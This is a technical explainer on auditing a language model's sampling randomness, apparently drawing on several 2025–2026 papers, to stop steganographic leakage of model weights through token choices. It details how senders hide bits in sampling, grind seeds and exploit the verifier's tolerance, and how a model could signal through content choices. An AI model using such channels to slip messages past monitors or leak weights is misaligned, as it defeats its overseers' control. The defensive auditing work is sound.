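# Auditing a language model's sampling randomness to block hidden messages in its choice of tokens

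## How random token choices can carry a hidden message

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark). Serving software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the response ends. Whoever controls the random picks can use them to send information. A reader who shares a secret with the sender can recover the random numbers from the tokens and decode a message from them. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking material is called steganography. Auditing the sampling randomness is a defence against it. An operator fixes the random numbers beforehand, and a trusted machine, the verifier, later recomputes the picks and compares them with the tokens that were sent.

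One reason to block hidden messages is to prevent theft of the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over a company's server and hides the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in the large volume of ordinary answers sent to customers every day.

### From probabilities to a token

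The model's raw output is a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. In an invented example, the four possible tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, these become roughly 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05 (own calculation, as are all later figures for this example).

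Many systems also drop the least probable tokens before drawing. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. In the example, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.75 both leave A with 2/3 and B with 1/3.

A pseudorandom generator computes all the random numbers for a response from a short value called the seed. Rinberg and colleagues write the random number for each token as a hash of the seed and the token's position. Anyone with the seed can therefore recompute it. The sampler is the code that turns the probabilities and the random number into one token. Two kinds of sampler are common.

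The inverse transform sampler, which Ollama and Hugging Face use, gives each token an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is the token's probability. It then draws a single uniform number u and picks the token whose interval contains u. A has the interval from 0 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.75, C from 0.75 to 0.875, and D from 0.875 to 1, so if u is 0.8, the sampler picks C.

The Gumbel-max sampler (vLLM uses it) draws a separate noise value for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability and takes the largest sum. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which one gets from a uniform number u as −ln(−ln u). Suppose the noise values for A to D are 0.1, 0.3, 2.0 and −0.5. The log probabilities are −0.69, −1.39, −2.08 and −2.08, the sums are −0.59, −1.09, −0.08 and −2.58, and C is the token. (The pseudocode in Rinberg and colleagues leaves out the logarithm,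 though their text has it; anyone copying the algorithm should put it back.)

*STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) uses an equivalent version of Gumbel-max that makes it easier to see why each token gets its proper probability, p_i. This version draws an exponentially distributed waiting time E_i for each token, divides it by p_i, and picks the token with the smallest result. Dividing by p_i turns E_i into the waiting time of an event that occurs at rate p_i. The chance that this event comes first is its share of the total rate, which is p_i because the rates sum to 1. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign gives back Gumbel-max.

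The two samplers produce the same distribution of text, but small errors affect them differently. With the inverse transform, a small error in one token's computed probability shifts the interval boundaries of every token after it on the line. With Gumbel-max, the same error changes the outcome only if the top two sums were already close.

### Message bits in place of random numbers

A sender can replace the random u with a value they choose. In the inverse transform example, the binary digits of u after the point determine the token. If the first digit is 0, u is below one half and the token is A. Digits starting with 10 give B, 110 gives C and 111 gives D.

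The sender encrypts the message by combining it with a keystream, a long run of pseudorandom bits that sender and receiver both compute from a shared key. To anyone without the key, the result looks like a series of coin flips. The sender then feeds these bits to the sampler as the digits of u. For example, the encrypted bits 1001110110 split into 10, 0, 111, 0 and 110, which select the tokens B, A, D, A and C. The receiver runs the model on the same text, computes the same intervals, reads the bits back from the tokens and decrypts them.

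The text keeps its distribution because half of all encrypted strings start with 0, a quarter with 10, and an eighth each with 110 and 111, which match the probabilities that the model assigned. Encryption produces these proportions. Plain ASCII text, for instance, starts every byte with a zero, and that pattern would show up in the choice of tokens.

On average, a token in the example carries 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. This equals the entropy of the distribution, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, because a token of probability p gives the receiver −log₂ p bits of information and H is the average of that quantity. The receiver sees only the tokens, so no code can send more than H bits per token on average while the tokens keep their normal frequencies.

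A sender who wanted to hide more could ignore the frequencies and choose evenly among the four tokens, for 2 bits per token. C and D would then appear twice as often as they should. A monitor who knows the model would collect about 0.25 bits of evidence per token, and after 40 tokens the odds against honest sampling would on average be about 1,000 to 1. So against a monitor who studies only the text, entropy is the sender's covert capacity, the largest number of hidden bits that can pass the check. The token-choice channel is the hidden capacity that comes from steering which plausible token the sampler draws.

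Entropy differs a lot from one position to the next. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a museum visit that has reached the word "Tyrannosaurus". The next word is almost certainly "Rex", and if its probability is 0.99 with a single alternative, the position has 0.08 bits of entropy (own calculation). Entropy also depends on the sampling settings. In the four-token example, temperature 0.5 lowers it from 1.75 to 1.19 bits, and top-k with k = 2 lowers it from 1.75 to 0.92. At temperature zero it is zero, because an honest sampler always picks the most likely token.

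### What actual schemes achieve

Real token probabilities are not exact powers of two, and most of the engineering in this field deals with that. Meteor, a scheme from 2021, uses encrypted message bits as u and counts as sent only the leading binary digits shared by all numbers in the chosen token's interval. If that interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6, it includes numbers on both sides of one half, which share no leading digit. The sender therefore transmits nothing, although a token with probability 0.2 could carry 2.3 bits (own calculation). Meteor then applies a new mask to the bits for the next token, so any information the token carried beyond the shared digits is lost.

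Minimum-entropy coupling, the idea behind the 2023 scheme iMEC, treats the encrypted message and the next token as two random variables. It looks for a joint distribution that keeps each variable's own probabilities unchanged while making the token as informative as possible about the message. This requires a good deal of computation and leaves some decoding errors.

Discop, also from 2023, makes several copies of the interval line, each rotated by a different amount, and uses the message bits to choose which copy to sample from. When two copies yield the same token, the receiver cannot tell which one was used, so the sender has to encode fewer bits. In the four-token example, two copies half a turn apart never yield the same token, because A fills half the line. With four copies, two of them always yield A. The basic scheme therefore carries 1 bit out of the available 1.75, and in general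 its capacity is limited by the probability of the most likely token. A variant that arranges the tokens in a tree of yes/no decisions recovers most of the lost capacity.

Newer schemes carry the remainder forward. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) represents the message as one large integer between 0 and 2^n. At each step the sender divides the current interval among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, emits the token whose slice contains the integer, and makes that slice the next interval. A token of probability p shrinks the interval by the factor p, so it transmits −log₂ p bits, and nothing is lost between steps.

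The basic version of this method has two flaws. Because the integer takes only whole values, a token with probability 0.65 might be chosen with probability 42,599/65,536, a tiny distortion that grows as the intervals narrow. The same digits are also used for several draws. Yan and Murawaki therefore rotate the integer within the current interval by a fresh keyed offset before every token, wrapping around at the ends. Because the offset is uniform, the integer's position is uniform whatever the message was, so each token is again chosen with exactly its own probability.

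Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, reach nearly the same rate by eliminating candidate messages. The sender and receiver keep a list of up to about a million candidates and use the shared key to draw a token for each. The sender emits the token drawn for the true message, and the receiver removes every candidate whose token differs. If the emitted token had probability 1/4, about a quarter of the list survives, so the token conveys 2 bits. When the list gets short, both sides replace each surviving candidate with two longer ones, one with a 0 added and one with a 1. The message ends with 20 known bits, which the receiver uses to identify the right candidate.

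The two papers report measurements of several schemes under comparable settings, with temperature 1 and the full vocabulary. The table gives hidden bits per token. The entropy column comes from the runs of the newest scheme in each row. The figures for Meteor and Discop are for their higher-capacity variants.

| Model | Entropy | Meteor | Discop | SparSamp (2025) | Newest scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
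| GPT-2 | 5.93 | 4.77 | 5.58 | 5.74 | 5.93 (Yan and Murawaki) |
| OPT-1.3b | 4.67 | 3.65 | 4.39 | 4.35 | 4.70 (Yan and Murawaki) |
| Llama-2-7b | 3.52 | 2.89 | 3.33 | 3.38 | 3.57 (Yan and Murawaki) |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.79 (Pang and Bai) |
| Qwen2 | 1.59 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 1.36 | 1.60 (Pang and Bai) |

A few entries are slightly above the entropy, which cannot be a real gain. Yan and Murawaki attribute theirs to the finite number of samples. Only they tested iMEC, which used 70 to 72 percent of the entropy.

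The drop between the third row and the fourth matters more to an auditor than the differences between schemes. In the first three rows, the models continued random web text from ten opening words, where almost anything can follow. In the last two, they answered instructions in a chat format, where the next token is often close to certain. At 0.79 to 1.60 bits per token, a chat answer of 500 tokens can hide roughly 400 to 800 bits, or 50 to 100 bytes (own calculation). That is a small amount, but it adds up to a lot for a service that sends out millions of answers.

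One practical obstacle reduces the sender's rate. Many receivers see text, not tokens, and the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. If the sender draws "week" and then "end", the receiver may read the single token "weekend" and lose track of the sender's choices. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Jiang, 2026) proves how much an error-free scheme must give up if its receiver follows only one way of splitting the text, and reports a measured loss of 7.2 to 9.0 percent of the entropy across English, Chinese and Japanese. Receivers that follow several splits at once recover nearly all of it, but need more model runs. Auditors therefore can't rely on this loss as a defence, and a safe bound on the sender's rate should count the full entropy.

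The other obstacle is that most schemes need the receiver to reproduce the sender's probabilities to the last bit. When Fleshman generated messages on one type of graphics processor and decoded them on another, arithmetic coding (a close relative of range coding) and Discop recovered none of them. His own scheme, STEALTH, uses the Gumbel-max sampler instead. The sender computes the noise from the key and a piece of the message. The receiver tries each possible piece and picks the one whose noise would make the sampler choose the observed tokens nearly every time. An occasional mismatch only slightly weakens the evidence for the right piece.

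Given enough text, STEALTH decoded every message Fleshman tested, even when the receiver ran a compressed model or one from a different family. It carried 0.37 to 0.43 bits per token for 256-bit messages on chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for arithmetic coding with an exactly matched receiver. Schemes that must survive edits to the text carry far less per token. *STEAD* (2026), which tolerates inserted, deleted and swapped tokens, reports its capacity in bits per thousand tokens.

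### Why reading the text is not enough

Statistical tests cannot, in general, pick out responses with hidden messages, as Hopper, Langford and von Ahn showed in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002). They call a scheme secure if no efficient test can tell its output from ordinary traffic, and they proved that secure schemes exist if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and nearly all of modern cryptography assumes they exist. A later journal version by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford adds that the sender must be able to sample from the ordinary traffic, which a server running the model can do by definition.

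The security proof for a language model scheme is short, and the steps in Pang and Bai are typical. The real scheme draws its random numbers from a keyed pseudorandom generator, and the proof replaces these with truly random numbers. If some efficient test of the text could detect the replacement, one could use it to tell pseudorandom numbers from random ones, which a sound generator rules out. With truly random numbers, each token has exactly the model's own probabilities, whatever the message, so the output is ordinary sampling. The proof allows the monitor to know the model, the tokenizer and everything about the scheme except the key, and even to choose the hidden message.

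Experiments agree with the proof. Fleshman trained detectors on thousands of comments. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best text-only detector stayed within 0.007 of 0.5, and detectors that could consult the sender's own model scored 0.48 to 0.52. The detectors with model access had some power, since they scored up to 0.67 against a deliberately crude version of arithmetic coding. Another test, which looks for missing rare tokens, falsely but clearly flagged a sampler that hid no message, because a standard PyTorch function rounds its running sums and draws the rarest tokens too seldom.

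All of this assumes that the monitor does not know what the random number should have been. A monitor that has the seed can work it out. Suppose the seed yields u = 0.31 at some position in the four-token example, so the honest token is A. A sender whose encrypted bits begin with 110 has to emit C instead. C is a plausible token, but if the monitor can also recompute the probabilities, this one token is enough to show that the sender did not follow the seed. An audit therefore has to check the draw itself by replay, which means recomputing the model's probabilities for the logged response and repeating the draw with the same seed.

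### Who might be sending

How much replay helps depends on where the sender sits.

Rinberg and colleagues study the case of a compromised server. The attacker controls the machine that produces the responses and can replace the sampler with any of the schemes above. The seed and the model's weights are genuine, but the tokens no longer follow from them. Replay can detect this mismatch, so the attacker can hide information only in the deviations that the verifier has to tolerate.

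A party that chooses the seed, such as a server operator who picks seeds freely or a user whose request sets one, can send a hidden message without altering the sampler. The seed can itself be the message. Otherwise, the sender can use seed grinding, which means generating the response with different seeds until one carries the wanted bits. This is an old method in steganography. Perry and colleagues describe a version for encrypted mail in which the sender re-encrypts a harmless letter until a keyed hash of the result equals the bit to be sent. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of attempts, to about 1,000 for 10 bits and about a million for 20 (own calculation). Replay will not reveal the message, because every token in the chosen response is correct for its seed.

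The last possible sender is the model, through the probabilities it computes. Suppose training has taught a model to write "begin" when some hidden bit is 0 and "start" when it is 1, with probability 0.999 in each case. The server is honest and the seed has not been manipulated. The verifier runs the same weights and computes the same 0.999, so it finds no discrepancy. Rinberg and colleagues state in a footnote that their scheme does not defend against a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

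The entropy limit does not help here either. When a token has probability 0.999, sampling can carry only about 0.01 bits (own calculation), but a reader who could not have predicted which of two words the model would favour still learns a full bit from seeing it. That bit comes from a content choice, a decision about what to say or how to say it that the model's computation makes regardless of the seed.

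## Setting the seed so that no sender can choose it

A replay starts from the logged seed, so a response passes even if the sender chose that seed. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume trusted randomness in their scheme (Assumption 5). A trusted cryptographic generator must supply the random numbers, the operator must tie them to the request, and no adversary may choose, bias or influence them.

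### The same weakness in signatures and encryption

Cryptographers have known about this problem since 1984, when Gustavus Simmons described it in digital signatures. Some signature schemes need a fresh random number for every signature. A dishonest signer can use bits of a hidden message as that number, and the signature still passes, because verification only checks that it matches the document and the public key. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Adam Young and Moti Yung later showed that a tampered device can leak its own secret key through outputs that look normal. In 2014, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway described algorithm-substitution attacks, in which someone replaces an encryption program with one whose ciphertexts look normal but reveal the plaintext to the attacker. Berndt and Liskiewicz proved in 2017 that a successful attack of this kind is formally equivalent to a secure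 steganographic scheme. In *Steganography Without Modification* (2026), Mächtle, Sander and colleagues trace this history and argue that the random numbers used in token sampling play the same role as the random number in a signature.

The usual remedy is to remove the signer's choice of random number. Deterministic versions of the signature standards DSA and ECDSA compute this number from the private key and the document, so an honest signer can produce only one signature per document. Someone with only the public key can't tell whether the signer followed this rule, so enforcing it requires a trusted party with the private key to repeat the computation. In an audit of a language model, the seed can likewise be a fixed function of the request, with the verifier holding the key needed to recompute it.

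### What a chosen seed can carry

Mächtle and colleagues measured how well a receiver can recover a seed from ordinary text. They generated 125 responses of up to 500 tokens with each of six open models, using a random 32-bit seed for each response. A receiver with the same model, prompt and sampling settings recovered the exact seed from 84.5 percent of the responses. Successful searches took an average of 34 seconds on one graphics processor.

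This works because each token is compatible with only some of the possible seeds. When two tokens are equally likely, the choice between them rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so a little more than 32 such choices would identify one seed among 4.3 billion (own calculation). A token that was certain to be chosen rules out no seeds, so the type of text matters. The last column of the table comes from a separate run on the same kinds of prompt.

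| Type of text | Seeds recovered | Positions with only one possible token |
|---|---|---|
| News, English | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| News, German | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| Stories | 92.7% | 3.9% |
| Biomedical answers | 80.0% | 8.1% |
| Python code | 56.7% | 24.4% |

In 44 of the 116 failures, the search hit its 100-second time limit while trying different ways of splitting the text into tokens. In the other 72, it ended without finding a unique seed.

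Mächtle and colleagues studied temperature and length in a harder setting, where the receiver doesn't know the prompt and can only approximate the probabilities. This setting also requires the sender to switch off top-p filtering. With responses of up to 1,000 tokens and a search over a million seeds, the receiver never found the right seed at temperature 0.1. The success rate was 17 to 19 percent at temperature 0.5, 42 to 46 percent at 0.7, and 66 to 74 percent at 1.1. Top-k made little difference. Low temperatures block the channel because, as with code, most tokens become nearly certain.

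At temperature 1.1, the receiver almost never recovered a full 32-bit seed from 100 tokens. By 600 to 800 tokens, recovery was perfect for most combinations of model and text type, with code again the main exception.

A 32-bit message in 500 tokens is 0.064 bits per token, which is 12 to 25 times less than the 0.79 to 1.60 bits per token that a sender who controls the sampler can send with chat models (own calculation). But replay does nothing to stop these 32 bits, and Mächtle and colleagues suggest that they could serve as a pointer into a public dataset or help to set up a larger channel.

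Longer seeds don't close the channel, because the sender and receiver can agree in advance to use only a few billion of the possible values, which the receiver can search. If the operator also publishes the seed with each response, the receiver doesn't need to search, and a longer seed lets the sender pass more hidden bits. A freely chosen 256-bit seed then carries 256 bits, or 0.51 bits per token (own calculation).

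An honestly chosen seed is easier to keep secret if it is long. In the unknown-prompt experiments, searching all 32-bit seeds took about 12 seconds. At the same speed, searching all 64-bit seeds would take about 1,600 years (own calculation). An operator who relies on a secret 32-bit seed should assume that outsiders can recover it.

### From the request to the seed

The procedure described here combines parts of several published designs. First, before any request arrives, the operator fixes everything that affects the draw except the seed. This includes the model weights, the sampler's code, the temperature, top-k and top-p, the maximum length and the stopping rule.

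Any setting the server is free to choose can carry a hidden message, just as a freely chosen seed can. For example, if a server could choose among 100 temperature values that each give a different response from the same seed, its choice could carry up to 6.6 bits (own calculation). Assumption 5 therefore requires a fixed configuration for the whole session. If the service lets users choose a temperature, it should offer only a few values and log the choice as part of the request, before the seed exists.

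*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving cryptographically that a particular model produced a response, calculates the seed partly from the settings, so a server that changes a setting also changes the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), another proof system, has the provider commit to its sampling rule in advance and leaves user-chosen sampling parameters out of its first version. The fixed configuration also has to cover methods that speed up generation. *DiFR* (2025) verifies responses by replaying them with a shared seed. It does not test speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, and each variant of that technique would need its own verification algorithm.

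When a request arrives, a trusted gateway gives it a number and logs it. Only then does the generator compute the seed:

seed = F_K(request number, hash of the prompt, hash of the settings, attempt number)

F_K is a pseudorandom function with a secret key K. Nobody without the key can predict the seed or search for a prompt that produces a seed they want. The verifier has the key, so it can recompute the seed from the log and confirm that the generator followed the formula.

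The secret key is necessary because, when someone is stealing model weights, the client may be the server's accomplice. Solberg's seed is a plain hash of the prompt, the settings, a commitment to the weights and a random value from the client. This protects an honest client from a dishonest server. If the two were cooperating, however, they would control or know every input, and they could try different client values until the hash gave a seed they liked.

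### From the seed to each token

The simplest way to get a token's random number is from the hash of the seed and position already described, H(seed, i). For the Gumbel-max sampler, the hash also includes the candidate token's index.

Solberg's sampler does the rest of the draw in whole numbers, so rounding can't give two machines different results. It gives the most likely token a weight of 4,096 and the other tokens proportionally less. It then takes 30 bits from the hash, scales them to the sum of the weights, and picks the token whose range contains the result. In the four-token example, the weights are 4,096, 2,048, 1,024 and 1,024, for a total of 8,192. A random number of 0.8 becomes 6,553. C covers the range from 6,144 to 7,167, so the sampler picks C, as the inverse transform did (own calculation).

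Computing each random number from a hash that includes the token's position also keeps a skipped draw from affecting later ones. Many random number generators keep an internal state that advances with each draw. Rinberg and colleagues point out that Ollama skips the draw when filtering leaves only one token. With such a generator, a verifier that draws anyway will be one number ahead from then on, and honestly sampled tokens will look wrong.

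### Retries and seed grinding

A sender who can't choose the seed may still be able to request another one, which is all that seed grinding requires. Hiding k bits takes about 2^k generations, so hiding 10 bits in a 500-token response requires generating about half a million tokens (own calculation, like all the figures for grinding below).

A sender needs far fewer generations to pass a message if each response carries fewer bits. Sending two bits takes four generations on average, so a sender can pass a 256-bit encryption key in 128 responses with 512 generations. At 10 bits per response, the same key would take about 26,600. A few hundred extra generations would be hard to notice in a busy service's use of computing power, so the operator has to count the seeds.

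The generator is the right place to limit how many seeds a server can try. With the seed, prompt and settings fixed, honest sampling gives only one response, apart from numerical noise, so the server needs a new seed to get another. If the generator issues at most R seeds per request, the server can encode a hidden message only by choosing which of R responses to send, and that choice carries at most log₂ R bits. A limit of three seeds allows 1.6 bits, or 0.003 bits per token in a 500-token response, and a limit of one prevents the server from sending anything through its choice of seed.

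Most retries don't need a new seed. If a machine crashes, the server can repeat the draw with the old seed. It can also reuse the seed when the verifier blocks a response before it is sent. Rinberg and colleagues suggest regenerating a blocked response, but if regeneration used a new seed, a sender could fail the check on purpose to get another draw. The log should record each attempt's number, seed, and reason, and whether the response was sent.

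A server can also influence the seed by refusing to answer, waiting for the client to resend the request, and repeating this until it gets a favorable seed. Solberg raises this problem and suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send their random value only after the server has committed to answering.

Even with a single seed, the server has some room for grinding, because numerical noise forces the verifier to accept more than one token at some positions. If a response has ten such positions with two acceptable tokens each, the server can try up to about 1,000 versions without asking for a new seed. When the random numbers depend only on the seed and the position, the server can compute them all in advance and use them to plan its search.

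Rinberg and colleagues propose making each random number also depend on the preceding text. The hash becomes H(K, seed, x), where x is the prompt and all tokens so far, so changing one token changes every later random number. This alone doesn't stop a server that can compute the hash, because it can still try different versions of the text and compute how each would continue. Every accepted deviation also gives the server a new set of draws for the rest of the response.

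The benefit comes from limiting how often the server can compute the hash. In the strictest version, a trusted system keeps the key and releases the next number only after the server has committed to the previous token. The server then gets numbers only for the sequence of tokens it has chosen, and can't go back to try another. In a looser version, the server computes the hash itself but must deliver tokens at a minimum speed, which leaves little time to try alternatives. Rinberg and colleagues expect either version to add little overhead compared with running the model.

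*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) applies a similar rule to whole messages between AI agents. The randomness for each message comes from a public source and depends on a digest of the earlier messages. Tailor warns that senders could otherwise keep drawing new randomness until they got a message that suited them.

### Who learns the seed

The generator and the verifier both need to know the seed. The server should receive it, or the individual random numbers, only after the gateway has logged the request. The user must not learn the seed before submitting the prompt, or they could tailor the prompt to the random numbers.

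If the operator tells the user the seed afterwards, outsiders can repeat the check. But the tighter limits on how much information the tokens can hide rely on the assumption that the receiver doesn't know the seed, and publishing it can also make a model's own signals easier to read. The operator should keep the seeds secret unless outsiders need to repeat the audit.

A server that knows a short seed can leak it in a handful of tokens, and the receiver can then compute all the remaining randomness. For their tighter limits, Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a seed with more bits than the response could carry. For 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 152,064, this means about 8,600 bits, or 1.1 kilobytes (own calculation). A trusted system can expand a short seed to this length and pass the expanded seed to the server.

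### Other ways to produce a seed

Keeping a secret key in a trusted generator is simple, but an outside auditor may not want to trust the operator's generator. The alternatives require trusting different parties.

Commit-and-reveal uses a cryptographic commitment. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing model providers, gives the standard construction, which hashes a value together with random padding. The operator commits to the seed this way and publishes the hash before the request arrives. The hash hides the seed, and the operator can't later reveal a different seed that matches it. The operator therefore can't adapt the seed to the prompt, but it could still have put a message into the seed before publishing the hash.

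In joint coin tossing, one party commits to a random value, the other sends its own, and the first then opens the commitment. The seed is a hash of both values, and it is random if at least one party is honest. However, the party that opens the commitment sees the seed first and can abandon the exchange if it dislikes the result. If the two parties are a user and a server working together, they can agree on any seed they want, so the operator's trusted side has to contribute a value.

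Song's system uses random values from both client and server, but Song says it does not prevent the server from grinding its own value. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking models run by many independent machines, hashes commitments from all participants to decide which parts of a computation to audit. If the commitments are visible as they come in, the last participant can compute the outcome for several versions of its own commitment and post the one that suits it best.

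A verifiable random function is a pseudorandom function whose output can be checked publicly. The holder of a secret key computes the output for an input and adds a proof, which anyone with the public key can use to confirm that the output is correct. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) lists online lotteries and the selection of leaders in blockchain networks among the uses of these functions. For an audit, the input would be the logged request. The key holder can't choose the output once the key and the input are fixed, but if it controlled any part of the input, such as the request number, it could try many inputs until it got an output it wanted.

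A public randomness beacon publishes a new random value at regular intervals. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes how auditors use the one run by NIST, the US standards agency. They must publish a statement before the beacon value appears, then hash the two together to get the seed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) warns that someone can still grind for a favorable seed if they register many candidates before the value appears and pick one afterwards, or if they are free to choose which past value to use.

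| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Delay before generation |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted generator | Nobody has compromised the generator or its key | Negligible |
| Commit-and-reveal | The committing party drew the seed at random | None, if it commits in advance |
| Joint coin tossing | One party is honest, and nobody can quit unnoticed after seeing the result | An exchange of messages |
| Verifiable random function | The holder fixed its key in advance and can't vary the input | Time to compute the output |
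| Public beacon | The beacon's operator neither chooses nor leaks values early, and a fixed rule selects the value | Wait for the next value |

The trusted generator is the best choice for a company that audits its own servers. The audit already depends on a trusted verifier, and a generator in the same protected environment adds little to what people have to trust. An outside auditor would do better with a verifiable random function whose public key the operator registers in advance, provided the operator can't alter the request log. A beacon is too slow for live chat, since every request would have to wait for a value published after the user sent it.

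### Whether users may set the seed

Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about whether attackers can set the seed. As a worst case, their threat model in section 4.2 allows outside attackers to control the random seeds, temperature, top-k and top-p of their queries, but their Assumption 5 rules all of this out. They also recommend that operators not let users set seeds.

Their formal security game doesn't cover chosen seeds either. It draws the seed at random and then gives it to the sender and, in the basic version, to the receiver. An adversary who only knows the seed is weaker than one who can choose it.

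A seed set by an outside user poses less risk of weight theft than one set by the server, because the user doesn't know the weights and so can't encode them in the seed. But the user can search for combinations of prompt and seed that create many positions where the verifier has to accept several tokens, which the server can then use to leak data. A compromised server might also replace the seed and claim that the user had asked for it, unless the gateway logged the request first. A user who sets seeds can also send hidden messages to anyone who reads the text, as Mächtle and colleagues demonstrated.

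An operator should therefore build the system to satisfy Assumption 5 and remove the seed from the options that users can set. Users who need repeatable answers can ask for a rerun by giving the number of an earlier response. The gateway then reuses the stored seed, but only with the same prompt and settings.

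## Replaying a response and scoring its tokens

The verifier judges a replayed response by measuring how close each logged token came to being selected in its draw. Most tokens are either clearly selected or miss by a wide margin. The difficult cases are the few positions where two honest machines could select different tokens.

### What the log has to contain

Rinberg and colleagues log the prompt, the seed, the response, the model release and the code version. A response can leave the data centre only if it answers a logged request. Without this rule, a server could send out text that the verifier never sees.

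The log should contain the tokens as well as the text. A verifier with only the text might split it into tokens that the server never drew, and score those. The gateway should convert the tokens to text itself, so that the server can't log one response and send another.

The verifier also needs the whole prompt as the model received it, including hidden instructions and the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Otherwise, the response may not match what the verifier's copy of the model produces. *DiFR*, which Karvonen and colleagues released in November 2025 and presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B and found that three diverged noticeably from the reference copy. Two of these used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

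Speculative decoding needs an extra log entry for each token. In one common version, the large model can accept a token that the small model drafted, reject it and draw a replacement from adjusted probabilities, or add one more token after accepting the whole draft. *DiFR* proposes logging which of these happened and running both models during replay. A compromised server could falsify this entry, so the verifier should work out from the seed which case applied.

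### One pass over the logged text

Generating a response again with the same seed and comparing the two versions works only until the first token that differs. If the server wrote "the cat sat on" and the verifier gets "the cat sat beside", every later token has a different context, so comparing the rest is pointless. Even if honest machines disagreed on only one token in 100, fewer than 1 percent of 500-token responses would match exactly (own calculation).

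At each position, the verifier therefore computes the probabilities from the prompt and the preceding tokens in the log, then repeats the draw with the random number for that position. If the server replaced a token, the mismatch appears at that token. The verifier checks later tokens in the same context the server used to draw them, so an early mismatch doesn't invalidate the rest of the check.

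Replay is also faster than generation, because a single pass over the prompt and response gives the probabilities for every response token at once. This works because a transformer's output at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the output at position 100 gives the probabilities for the first response token, the output at position 101 gives those for the second, and so on. An off-by-one error here would match tokens with the wrong probabilities and make all the scores meaningless.

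Servers already use the same kind of pass, known as prefill, to read prompts. It is faster than ordinary generation, which has to reload the model's stored intermediate results from memory for each new token. Rinberg and colleagues put the typical gain in throughput at 3 to 10 times. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) claim up to 100 times for the same kind of replay in *TOPLOC*. The lower range is safer for budgeting hardware.

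The parallel pass does its arithmetic in a different order from token-by-token generation, which is one source of numerical noise.

### Exact matching and its limits

The simplest score is the number of logged tokens that differ from the verifier's own draws. In the *DiFR* experiments, the verifier reproduced 97 to nearly 100 percent of honest tokens when both it and the server ran vLLM. For one model, the rate fell to 95 percent when the server used Hugging Face's software instead.

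A verifier that rejected every response with a mismatch would therefore block most long answers. But if it tolerates a fixed number of mismatches, the sender can use any token in those positions. Rinberg and colleagues point out that each mismatch can then carry as many bits as it takes to identify a token in the vocabulary. With 152,064 tokens, that is 17.2 bits, so ten tolerated mismatches could carry 172 bits (own calculation).

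The match rate is also imprecise. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed responses with the wrong seed, 76 to 85 percent of the tokens still matched, because many tokens are nearly certain whatever the random number is. Counting mismatches treats a swap between two almost equally likely synonyms the same as a word the model would almost never have chosen, so the verifier needs a score that distinguishes between them.

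### Scoring an inverse transform draw

Rinberg and colleagues define such a score, the fixed-seed sampling likelihood, as the probability that an honest server with this seed would have produced this token, given the numerical noise in its computed probabilities. Measuring it directly would require running the model many times at every position, so they estimate it from a single run and an assumption about the size of the noise.

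For the inverse transform sampler, let the token's interval run from a to b, and let u be the random number from the seed. Numerical noise shifts the ends of the interval slightly. The estimate keeps the ends fixed and blurs u instead, replacing it with a normal distribution centred on u. The standard deviation of this distribution, σ, is the noise width. The score is the part of the distribution that falls inside the token's interval:

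score = Φ((b − u) / σ) − Φ((a − u) / σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The software adds a tiny constant to the score, so that a score of zero doesn't produce minus infinity, and stores the logarithm of the result. *DiFR* uses the same formula and calls the method Token-IPT-DiFR.

Suppose the noise width is 0.01 and the verifier computes probabilities of 0.495 for "large", 0.300 for "big" and 0.205 for "huge". Their intervals run from 0 to 0.495, from 0.495 to 0.795 and from 0.795 to 1.

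| Random number u | "large" | "big" | "huge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.497 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With u = 0.497, the verifier draws "big", but u is only 0.002 past the boundary, which is a fifth of the noise width. An honest server that computed 0.498 for "large" would have picked "large". The score for "large" is Φ(−0.2), or 0.42, and "big" gets the remaining 0.58. Both tokens pass, so they form the accepted set at this position, and a sender can choose between them.

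With u = 0.2, the nearest boundary between two words is 29.5 noise widths away, so only "large" passes. If the log contains "big" here, ordinary rounding doesn't explain it.

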